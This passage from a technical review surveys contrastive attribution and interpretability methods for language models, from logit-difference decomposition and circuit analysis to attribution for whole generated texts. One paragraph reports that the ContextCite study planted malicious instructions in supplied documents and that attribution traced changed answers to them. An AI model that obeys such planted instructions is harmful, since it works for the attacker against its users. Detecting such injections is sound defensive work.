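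Contrastive and ordinary explanations matched the human annotations about equally well, with differences in kappa of at most 0.06 across all professions. For this comparison, Eberle and colleagues kept only as many of the model's top-scoring words as people had marked. This makes the two sets comparable but discards the sizes of the scores, so the comparison can't show whether a contrastive explanation is more concentrated. In a hand-picked biography of a nurse, for example, the ordinary explanation gave "worked" the highest score and the contrastive one "abortion".

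For a classifier with few labels, adding a foil often changes the explanation little, and least when the classifier is confident. For RoBERTa, the model's certainty correlated at 0.6 to 0.73 with the similarity between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations.

These results leave the question open for generated text, because even T5 was choosing among only five or eight labels. Eberle and colleagues think contrast is most useful for generative models, citing their T5 results and those of Yin and Neubig. But T5's low correlations show only that the two kinds of explanation differ, not which is more faithful.

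### Testing faithfulness without breaking the text

Deletion tests suit BERT better than GPT-2, because BERT was trained on text with masked words and GPT-2 on complete text. With GPT-2, the tests may measure how well the model handles sentences with missing words rather than whether the scores were right.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured this damage on Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They used a general version that follows instructions and one they had fine-tuned for each task. They counted a text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 per cent of the original texts.

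When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted high-scoring words from film reviews, 20 to 81 per cent of the reviews became abnormal for the general version of the model, depending on which attribution method had picked the words. Replacing the words with a mask token made at least 93 per cent abnormal. Blocking the model's attention to the words, as Ye and colleagues do for erasure, still made 63 to 81 per cent abnormal. For the fine-tuned version, the figure was never above 2.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to changes of style.

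Their own test replaces important words instead of deleting them, using separately trained editors like the one in MiCE. The test masks the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and has an editor fill them in to suit the foil, which is the classifier's second-ranked label. If Gemma's label doesn't change, the test masks another 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent. A more faithful method should find the decisive tokens sooner and so need less masking. For the general version, only 1 to 11 per cent of the edited reviews were abnormal.

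The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked when using the smallest editor. The texts were short film reviews (SST-2), longer ones (IMDB) and news articles on four topics (AG-News). KernelSHAP resembles LIME but takes its weights from the theory behind Shapley values.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | General, SST-2 | General, IMDB | General, AG-News |
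|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On film reviews, the gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random choice for the fine-tuned version. For the general version, the best method beat random choice by only about four percentage points, and on news articles no method did so consistently. The test has little room to show differences there, because a text scores 50 if its label never changes, and even random choices average about 45.

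The poor results for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP may have another cause. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested every method in a contrastive form, but for these two they first rescaled the target's scores and the foil's scores to the same overall length:

$$S^{C} = \frac{S^{t}}{\lVert S^{t} \rVert} - \frac{S^{f}}{\lVert S^{f} \rVert}$$

Suppose two words have scores of 4 and 3 for the target and 0.4 and 0.3 for the foil. Plain subtraction gives 3.6 and 2.7. After rescaling, both pairs become 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference is zero for each word, although both strongly favour the target. Integrated Gradients doesn't need this rescaling, because a word's score for the difference between target and foil equals its target score minus its foil score. They also used only five steps to approximate the integral, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300.

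The test gives some reason to prefer the gradient norm and erasure for contrastive explanations of a classifier. It doesn't show whether contrast makes any of the methods more faithful, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not also test the ordinary versions. They note that an editor might change the classifier's output through a shortcut instead of changing the meaning of the text, as MiCE did with film ratings. Applying the test to "barking" would require an editor that can rewrite a sentence so that "crying" becomes its natural next word.

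### What scores that add up cannot show

People often take a positive score to mean that the model's output would rise with more of that feature and fall with less. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion can be no better than a guess for a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which KernelSHAP approximates.

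The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, in any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

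$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $A$ and lowers that of $B$, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the output will rise or fall.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and to any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. They treat the user's decision as a hypothesis test, for instance of whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

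$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like $B$, with any local behaviour near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. The theorem therefore concerns what a user can conclude without knowing more about the model, and doesn't prove that the scores mislead for every trained network.

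Adding a foil does not avoid the problem. The difference between the logits of "barking" and "crying" is also a function of the input, and contrastive Integrated Gradients is complete and linear for that function. A positive score for "dog" therefore doesn't guarantee that a small change in the word's embedding would have the effect the score seems to imply.

The three methods that Yin and Neubig adapted are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. That guarantee doesn't extend to large changes, such as replacing "dog" with "baby". Erasure directly measures the effect of one large change.

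In experiments with neural networks trained on images or tables of data, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding features that the model ignores. Simpler methods, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did better on tables, but were no better than random on images. None of the experiments used text. Even for a very simple family of one-feature models, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

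*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions if some of the features are correlated, whereas the negative result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires models that can take complicated shapes. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. In language, there are many cases where a group makes more sense than a single word. If a sentence contains both "Katherine" and "she", either may be enough to make GPT-2 prefer "herself". Erasing only one would then change little, so both would get low scores, although erasing the two together could reverse the preference.

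Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether GPT-2 would still prefer "barking" to "crying" if the sentence were about a baby, an analyst can replace "dog" with "baby" and compare the two logits again. This directly answers the question for that one replacement, but each of the six words could be replaced with thousands of others.

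## From 2022: following the preference through the model's layers

A contrastive score for "dog" can show that the word favoured "barking" over "crying", but not how GPT-2 used the word to make its prediction. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. From 2022 onwards, researchers divided logit differences among these parts and traced them back through the layers to the input.

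### Splitting the logit difference

At every position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, and every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its own output to it. The final list $h$ is therefore a sum. To get the logit of a token, the model multiplies $h$ by that token's output vector $u$. For a target $t$ and a foil $f$, this gives

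$$z_t - z_f = h \cdot (u_t - u_f) = \sum_{c} o_c \cdot (u_t - u_f)$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, and the sum includes the original embedding. The difference $u_t - u_f$ plays the same role as the direction onto which Jacovi and colleagues projected their classifier's evidence for "dentist" over "surgeon".

Here is an invented example with only two numbers in the residual stream. The output vector is (2, 1) for "barking" and (2, −1) for "crying", so the difference is (0, 2).

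| Component | Adds to the stream | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head A | (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Feed-forward layer | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Sum | (5, 1) | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Head A adds the most to "barking", but it adds nearly as much to "crying". Head B contributes most to the preference, and the feed-forward layer reduces it.

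GPT-2 divides $h$ by its standard deviation before the final multiplication, and that standard deviation depends on all the components together. The contributions therefore add up exactly only if the analyst holds this divisor fixed at its actual value. They also cover only what each component adds directly. An early head may add nothing to either logit and still determine the outcome by changing what later heads do.

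### Mary or John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 small. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The natural foil is "John". They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

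Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, yet gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names. The logit difference excludes those words and compares only the two names, which is the choice Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

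To find the heads responsible, they developed a technique called path patching. They ran GPT-2 on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then took one head's output from the copy and inserted it into the original run, but only along the direct paths to a chosen later component. If the average logit difference fell sharply, that path mattered. They started at the logits and worked backwards, which gave them the following account, told here in the order of the computation:

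1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Four heads carry this information to the last position. They mainly pass on where the first "John" stands, which steers later heads away from it.
3. Three "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

Two further heads lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

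The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that if GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 gave "John" the higher logit 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John, that happened 0.4 per cent of the time.

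Other results make the circuit look less complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. A smaller circuit without these backup heads came closer to the full model's logit difference than the larger circuit did, so a good match does not prove that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by up to 3.09. The study also left the feed-forward layers unexplained, although GPT-2 cannot do the task when every such layer after the first is disabled.

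Researchers have kept using the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

### Contrasting two sentences or two answers

Wang and colleagues combined the logit difference, which contrasts two answers to the same sentence, with path patching, which contrasts two sentences. Path patching refines activation patching, a method in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue from there.

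Applying Lipton's Difference Condition requires two actual cases to compare. Contrastive attribution has only one, but activation patching provides a second. If GPT-2 prefers "Mary" in one sentence and not in another, the researcher can look for the activation that makes the difference.

The two approaches therefore support different claims about causes. Splitting the logit difference shows what a head added in a particular run, but not what would have happened without it. The name movers add a great deal, yet GPT-2 still performs well when they are disabled. Activation patching shows the effect of a change, but only of replacing an activation with one from a particular second prompt. If the second prompt also repeats a name, patching leaves the information about repetition in place, and the heads that detect it may seem unimportant. That is why Wang and colleagues used sentences with three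 different names. Tan and colleagues point out that a suitable second prompt is often hard to construct for errors that occur in ordinary use.

A researcher who patches an activation must choose how to measure the effect. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measured by probability, the same contribution can therefore look much larger in one sentence than in another.

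*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how much the choice between probability and logit difference matters when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact about a named subject. The experiments patched feed-forward layers five at a time and applied both measures to the same patches. Probability made the last token of the subject look more important to the recall than the logit difference did, though neither measure is wrong. In one version of the experiment, the ratio used to express that token's prominence was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. In another, it was 1.74 and 0.77.

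Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that reduce the right answer's logit. If that answer has a probability of 1 per cent, such a component can lower the probability by at most one percentage point, however much it reduces the logit.

Counting changed answers is an even cruder measure. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which patches GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the main measure is the fraction of the logit difference that a patch removes. A patch that reduced the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 would remove 86 per cent of it, but a count of changed answers would miss this because GPT-2 would still prefer the same name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous measures for exploring a model but describes counts of right answers as useful for confirming a finding.

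The logit difference can also miss changes in the model's output. If a patch lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, their difference stays the same, even if the model now writes "the" instead. A researcher who wants to know what the model will write should check the probabilities too.

### Tracing the difference back to the words

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods that, unlike a circuit of heads, give each input word a score. Neither method uses patching.

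An attention head forms a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution to the logit difference splits into one part per position. This split requires holding the attention weights and the normalisation divisor fixed. For each position, the Logit method adds up these parts over all heads and layers and credits the total to the token at that position.

But by the middle layers, the position of "dog" also contains information from "stop" and other earlier words. ALTI-Logit estimates this mixing. For each layer $l$, it builds a table $C^l$ with the share of every position in the layer below, and multiplies the tables together:

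$$M^{l} = C^{l} \cdot C^{l-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

The result gives each input word's share in each position at layer $l$. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the position of "upon" adds 10 to the logit of "time", and the next position adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of its own position and a quarter of the next, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6, whereas the Logit method would have given it all 10.

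Ferrando and colleagues tested both methods on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. They used nine of the BLiMP sets, four sets of longer sentences about subject-verb agreement, and the indirect-object task. The agreement sentences include nouns other than the subject that can lead the model to choose the wrong verb form. Every method compared explained a logit difference or a difference in model outputs. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the marked evidence for GPT-2 small, averaged over the sets in each group.

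| Method | BLiMP | Longer agreement sentences | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Tracking the mixing helped most when the evidence was far from the verb. When the evidence was a determiner such as "this", one or two tokens away, Logit did better than ALTI-Logit in all four sets. ALTI-Logit did better than older methods on average, but not in every set. For "Gerald is hated by the teachers", where the marked evidence is "hated", the gradient norm had an MRR of 0.75 and ALTI-Logit 0.50. The gradient norm also did better in the set where the rule marks "Even", though that rule is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

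The perfect score on the indirect-object task needs careful interpretation, because the rule marks "Mary" as the evidence and a method only has to identify which name GPT-2 copied. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the repeated "John" makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Logit and ALTI-Logit both take the attention weights as given, so they show which information the heads moved but don't credit "John" for directing the heads' attention to "Mary".

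ALTI-Logit also does not trace the contributions of feed-forward layers back to the words that produced them. Ferrando and colleagues can still calculate what these layers add to the logit difference, and they found individual units with a clear grammatical function. After "this" or "that", one unit raises the logits of singular nouns such as "movie" relative to plurals such as "movies".

### Passing the difference backwards

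Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers had already used on translation systems, does continue through the feed-forward layers. For a contrastive explanation, the score it passes backwards is the logit difference. In a layer that forms weighted sums, each input $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

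$R_j$ is the score of unit $j$ in the layer above, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number, with the same sign as the sum, that prevents division by zero. If a function has one input and one output, the whole score passes through.

Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, the attention weights and the information at each position. An earlier version of LRP for Transformers treats the weights as fixed, as ALTI-Logit does. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the score equally between the two factors. This means they also have to pass a score back through the softmax that produces the weights. If $x_i$ is the raw attention score for position $i$, $s_i$ the resulting weight, and $R'_i$ the score that has arrived at that weight, then

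$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

The softmax returns equal weights even when all the raw scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input words. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a bias term, so the input words' scores may not add up to the full logit difference. In return, their method can credit the repeated "John" for directing attention to "Mary".

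The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the input. Erasure would take more than 12,000 runs for an average prompt in one of the tests used by Tan and colleagues. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that a modified gradient × input gives the same scores as AttnLRP. Their program ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP program.

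Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on several language and vision models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Arras and colleagues compared it with ALTI-Logit and the older LRP on about 29,000 natural sentences, using each method to explain why a model preferred a singular verb to a plural one or the reverse. While preparing the data, they found that Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each of the longer agreement sentences, even if it belonged to another verb. On the data from Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit's MRR for GPT-2 small was 0.81 rather than about 0.60.

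| Model | Random scores | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | ALTI-Logit | Older LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.149 | 0.316 | 0.718 | – | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT large | 0.149 | 0.249 | 0.551 | – | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.551 | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.546 | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.326 | 0.407 | 0.366 | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 |
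| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.326 | 0.413 | 0.311 | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit was clearly best on the GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures are largely similar. A good result on one family of models is therefore weak evidence for using the same method on another. No method placed more than 41 per cent of its positive score on the subject in any of the six models, even where it usually ranked the subject first.

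Like the BLiMP scores, these figures measure plausibility. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare LRP scores with erasure instead, and object to the rule of equal division. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the equal split assigns 6 to the 2, 6 to the 3 and 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function and the inputs are the same in both cases, so an explanation of what the function does should not change.

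You and colleagues also tested BERT classifiers of film reviews. On short reviews, AttnLRP's scores correlated with erasure at 0.22, against 0.52 for a version of LRP that keeps the attention weights fixed. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. In a test that deleted words in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews and slightly worse on long ones.

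Erasure is not a neutral standard either. In the multiplication example, it gives each of the three numbers a score of 24, because replacing any of them with 0 makes the product 0. The scores then add up to three times the output. The low correlation shows that AttnLRP is a poor substitute for erasure on these classifiers, but it doesn't show that AttnLRP misrepresents how they work. None of these comparisons shows whether adding a foil makes LRP more faithful, and You and colleagues did not test text generators.

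### Attribution graphs

LRP also gives a score to every hidden state, the list of numbers at one position after one layer. These scores show which states the preference passed through, but not how it moved between them. Tan and colleagues recover these connections by sending each hidden state's score back to the layer below separately, and they pack many of these calculations into one backward pass. This gives them a graph whose nodes are hidden states and whose edges are the amounts passed between them. The calculation starts from a logit difference, so the graph explains a preference for one token over another. Tan and colleagues used such graphs to study errors on standard tests.

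A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so a node in this graph has no obvious meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use smaller units called features. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers is called a replacement model.

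In these graphs, the nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the most probable output tokens. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another, with the attention weights and normalisation held at their actual values. By default, the graph explains an output token's logit minus the average logit of the vocabulary, rather than the difference between its logit and that of a chosen foil. Because the edges are linear, an analyst can start from that difference instead.

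The transcoder does not reproduce the feed-forward layers exactly. Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes for the part it misses, so that the sums are correct for the prompt under study. But an error node has no label, and the graph does not show what caused it. If much of the preference for "barking" comes through error nodes, the labelled features explain only the rest. The features may also produce the right result by a different mechanism from the original model's, so Ameisen and colleagues check parts of a graph by changing features in the original model and observing the effect.

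Fixing the attention weights leaves the same gap as in ALTI-Logit. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the second "John" made the heads attend to "Mary". The graphs of Tan and colleagues can include that influence, because AttnLRP passes part of the score back through the attention weights. They also don't need a transcoder, which researchers must train separately for every model, and they can handle much longer prompts.

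## From 2023: explaining whole outputs instead of single tokens

A logit difference compares two tokens at one position. Chatbot users are more likely to ask why the chatbot gave one answer instead of another, and an answer may be hundreds of tokens long. From 2023, researchers extended input attribution from single tokens to whole texts.

### A matrix of scores

Inseq, the software library by Sarti and colleagues, runs a model, attributes each token the model generates, and collects the results in a matrix. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input token $i$ for generated token $j$. Most gradient methods first return one number for every entry of a token's embedding, or 768 numbers per token for the smallest GPT-2. Inseq's aggregators merge these numbers into one score per token, and the scores for the pieces of a split word into one score per word. For a summary, they can also merge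 word scores into sentence scores.

A word's score depends on how the scores of its pieces are merged. If "Expl" has a score of 2 and "anation" a score of −0.5, "Explanation" gets 1.5 from a sum, 0.75 from an average and 2 from a maximum. A sum preserves the total but tends to favour words with many pieces. If the model wrote the word itself, "Expl" becomes an input for "anation", and probably a strong one, so part of the merged score is the word's contribution to itself.

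A user can also give Inseq a finished text. The library then skips generation and makes the model process the text token by token, as if the model had generated it. This forced decoding lets users explain a foil sentence that the model never generated. Sarti and colleagues caution that it has limitations when the text is very unlike the model's own output. Every prediction then depends on a prefix that the model would almost never have produced.

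Inseq lets the user choose which number to explain at each step. One built-in choice, taken from Yin and Neubig, is the probability of the target minus the probability of the foil. This can give different scores from the logit difference. In the earlier four-word example, "stop" added one point to both "barking" and "crying", so it scored 0 when we contrasted their logits. If we contrast their probabilities, gradient × input gives "stop" a score of 0.11. The word raises both probabilities and lowers that of "walking", and "barking" gains more because it was already more probable. To isolate the evidence that separates the two words, an analyst can instead use the difference of log-probabilities, which Inseq users can define themselves.

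Another aggregator combines two matrices, such as those of a target text and a foil text. The user has to subtract one matrix from the other before taking the norm of each token's scores, as with the contrastive gradient norm.

### When two texts stop matching

Subtracting one matrix from another works well if the texts have the same length and differ in one word. But suppose a model answers "Where does the dog sleep?" with "In the kitchen." and the foil is "In the old shed." The subtraction then compares "kitchen" with "old" in the third position and a full stop with "shed" in the fourth, and the foil's fifth token has no counterpart.

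A contrast between the probabilities of the whole texts avoids the need to match positions. For a target text $y$ of $T$ tokens, a foil text $y'$ of $T'$ tokens and a prompt $x$, it is

$$D(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T'} \log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

As long as the two texts are identical, their terms cancel. Where they first differ, both tokens have the same softmax denominator, so the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their logits. After that point, the texts have different prefixes and different denominators, so the analyst has to use log-probabilities instead of logits.

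If the texts diverge early, an explanation of $D$ may cover little beyond the first difference. For example, "You cannot bring your dog here" has a polite French translation with "Vous" and later "votre", and a familiar one with "Tu" and later "ton". Suppose the model gives "Vous" a probability of 0.80 and "Tu" 0.16. Later, "votre" has a probability of 0.98 in the polite version, and "ton" has 0.97 in the familiar one. The first words contribute 1.61 to $D$ and the possessives 0.01. If the remaining words are equally predictable in both versions, nearly all of the explanation concerns the choice of "Vous" over "Tu".

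The analyst could instead choose the ungrammatical foil that begins with "Vous" but has "ton". If "ton" now has a probability of 0.01, the possessives contribute 4.58, and the main evidence is the "Vous" already in the text. Both foils are reasonable, but they lead to different explanations of the same translation.

Length causes a separate problem, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token text has a log-probability of −0.67 and a ten-token text has −2.23. The shorter text is therefore 4.8 times as probable, regardless of content. Each output token also adds its own attribution scores for the prompt, so a long foil can dominate the explanation. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this effect, but it would also shrink a decisive difference of 4 at one token to 0.04 in a text of 100 tokens.

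To calculate $D$, the analyst holds both texts fixed, so the term for "votre" measures how the prompt affects that word given that "Vous" comes before it. The part of the prompt that led to "Vous" gets credit for "Vous", but not for the effect of "Vous" on "votre". The calculation also doesn't show what the model would write if the prompt changed, since the original wording can become less probable even when the answer stays the same. A foil helps with this only if the change lowers the probability of both texts by a similar factor.

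### Removing sentences and scoring the same answer

Researchers can hold an answer fixed and still learn a good deal by changing the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to know which sentences of a supplied document had led a model to make a particular statement. They make copies of the document in which each sentence has an even chance of being dropped. For each copy, they force the model through its original answer and record the answer's probability $f(v)$. Then they fit a linear model:

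$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the copy contains sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The method resembles LIME, but all copies count equally. The fitting procedure penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

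The left-hand side is the answer's log-odds. For a long answer, $f(v)$ is so small that the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. To explain a preference for one answer over another, an analyst could put $D$ on the left instead and score both answers for every copy.

Random removal also helps when two sentences state the same fact. Suppose the left-hand side is 0 if the copy has at least one of them and −4 if it has neither. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so erasure would give both a score of 0. Random copies give each sentence a weight of 2, if we ignore the penalty. A linear model still can't describe this case correctly, since it predicts that removing just one sentence would lower the value by 2.

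Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat erasure, the gradient norm, attention weights and semantic similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did much worse on Phi-3-mini. The second measure favours ContextCite because its linear model is trained to predict the effect of random removals.

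They also hid malicious instructions in the documents, as an attacker might on a web page that a chatbot reads. When an attack changed the answer, the hidden instruction was the top-scoring source more than 95 per cent of the time. To explain a single statement, they hold the earlier part of the answer fixed. The source sentence for a fact may therefore score low when the answer repeats that fact.

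The method requires the probability of a text that the user supplies. That is easy to get when the model runs locally but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface, according to Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. They use the same probabilities for a method that does not leave gaps in the prompt. Instead of removing token $i$, they average over every token that could have stood in its place:

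$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x_{\neg i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

The prompt $x_{i \to w}$ has token $w$ at position $i$, and $p(w \mid x_{\neg i})$ is the probability of finding $w$ there given the rest of the prompt. A model that reads from left to right does not give this probability directly, so it is computed from the probabilities of complete prompts with Bayes' rule. Suppose the only possible words are "black" and "white", each with a probability of one half. If the answer has a probability of 0.4 after "black" and 0 after "white", the average is 0.2. The probability after "black" is twice the average, so "black" gets a score of log 2, or 0.69.

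This is also a contrast, but it compares the actual word in the prompt with its possible replacements rather than comparing two answers. An exact calculation takes a lot of compute because, for a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it must evaluate five million altered prompts.

Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. In one case, a small Llama model gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with "Passage". The word's second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model strongly preferred "entence" in its place. When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. Such cases show that the scores can help someone improve a prompt, but seven prompts are too few to judge how faithful the scores are in general.

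### Letting the model answer again

Instead of scoring the original answer, researchers can let the model write a new one for each altered prompt. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, did this to calculate Shapley values for generated text. Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the parts of the input, normally require a probability for every possible output. That is feasible for a handful of labels but not for free text. Enouen and colleagues treat each part of the input as a voter that supports one of the answers the model generates. The score of part $i$ for answer $y$ is

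$$\varphi_i(y) = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max\big(0,\; p(y \mid S \cup \{i\}) - p(y \mid S)\big)\Big]$$

where $S$ is a random selection of the other parts.

Suppose document A says that a meeting is on Monday and document B says Tuesday. The model answers "unknown" with neither document, "Monday" with A or with both, and "Tuesday" with B alone. If each run counts as one vote for the answer it produces, adding A always changes the answer to "Monday", so A scores 1 for "Monday". Adding B changes the answer to "Tuesday" only when A is absent, so B scores ½ for "Tuesday" and 0 for "Monday". The foil "Tuesday" came from running the model with B alone, so the analyst did not have to name it in advance.

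Generating so many answers is slow. With ten documents and 100 random orders, an ordinary Shapley calculation took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor. Enouen and colleagues first score whole documents, then sentences in the important documents, then words in the important sentences. They also store the model's answers and check in a single pass whether it would repeat one of them, generating a new answer only if it would not. These changes reduced the time to about an hour or less. With a model that reads each document separately, scoring whole documents took less than ten seconds.

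In principle, the voting method needs only the model's answers, but the time-saving check requires its token probabilities. Enouen and colleagues point out that these probabilities could also be used to compute contrastive Shapley values between the answers found.

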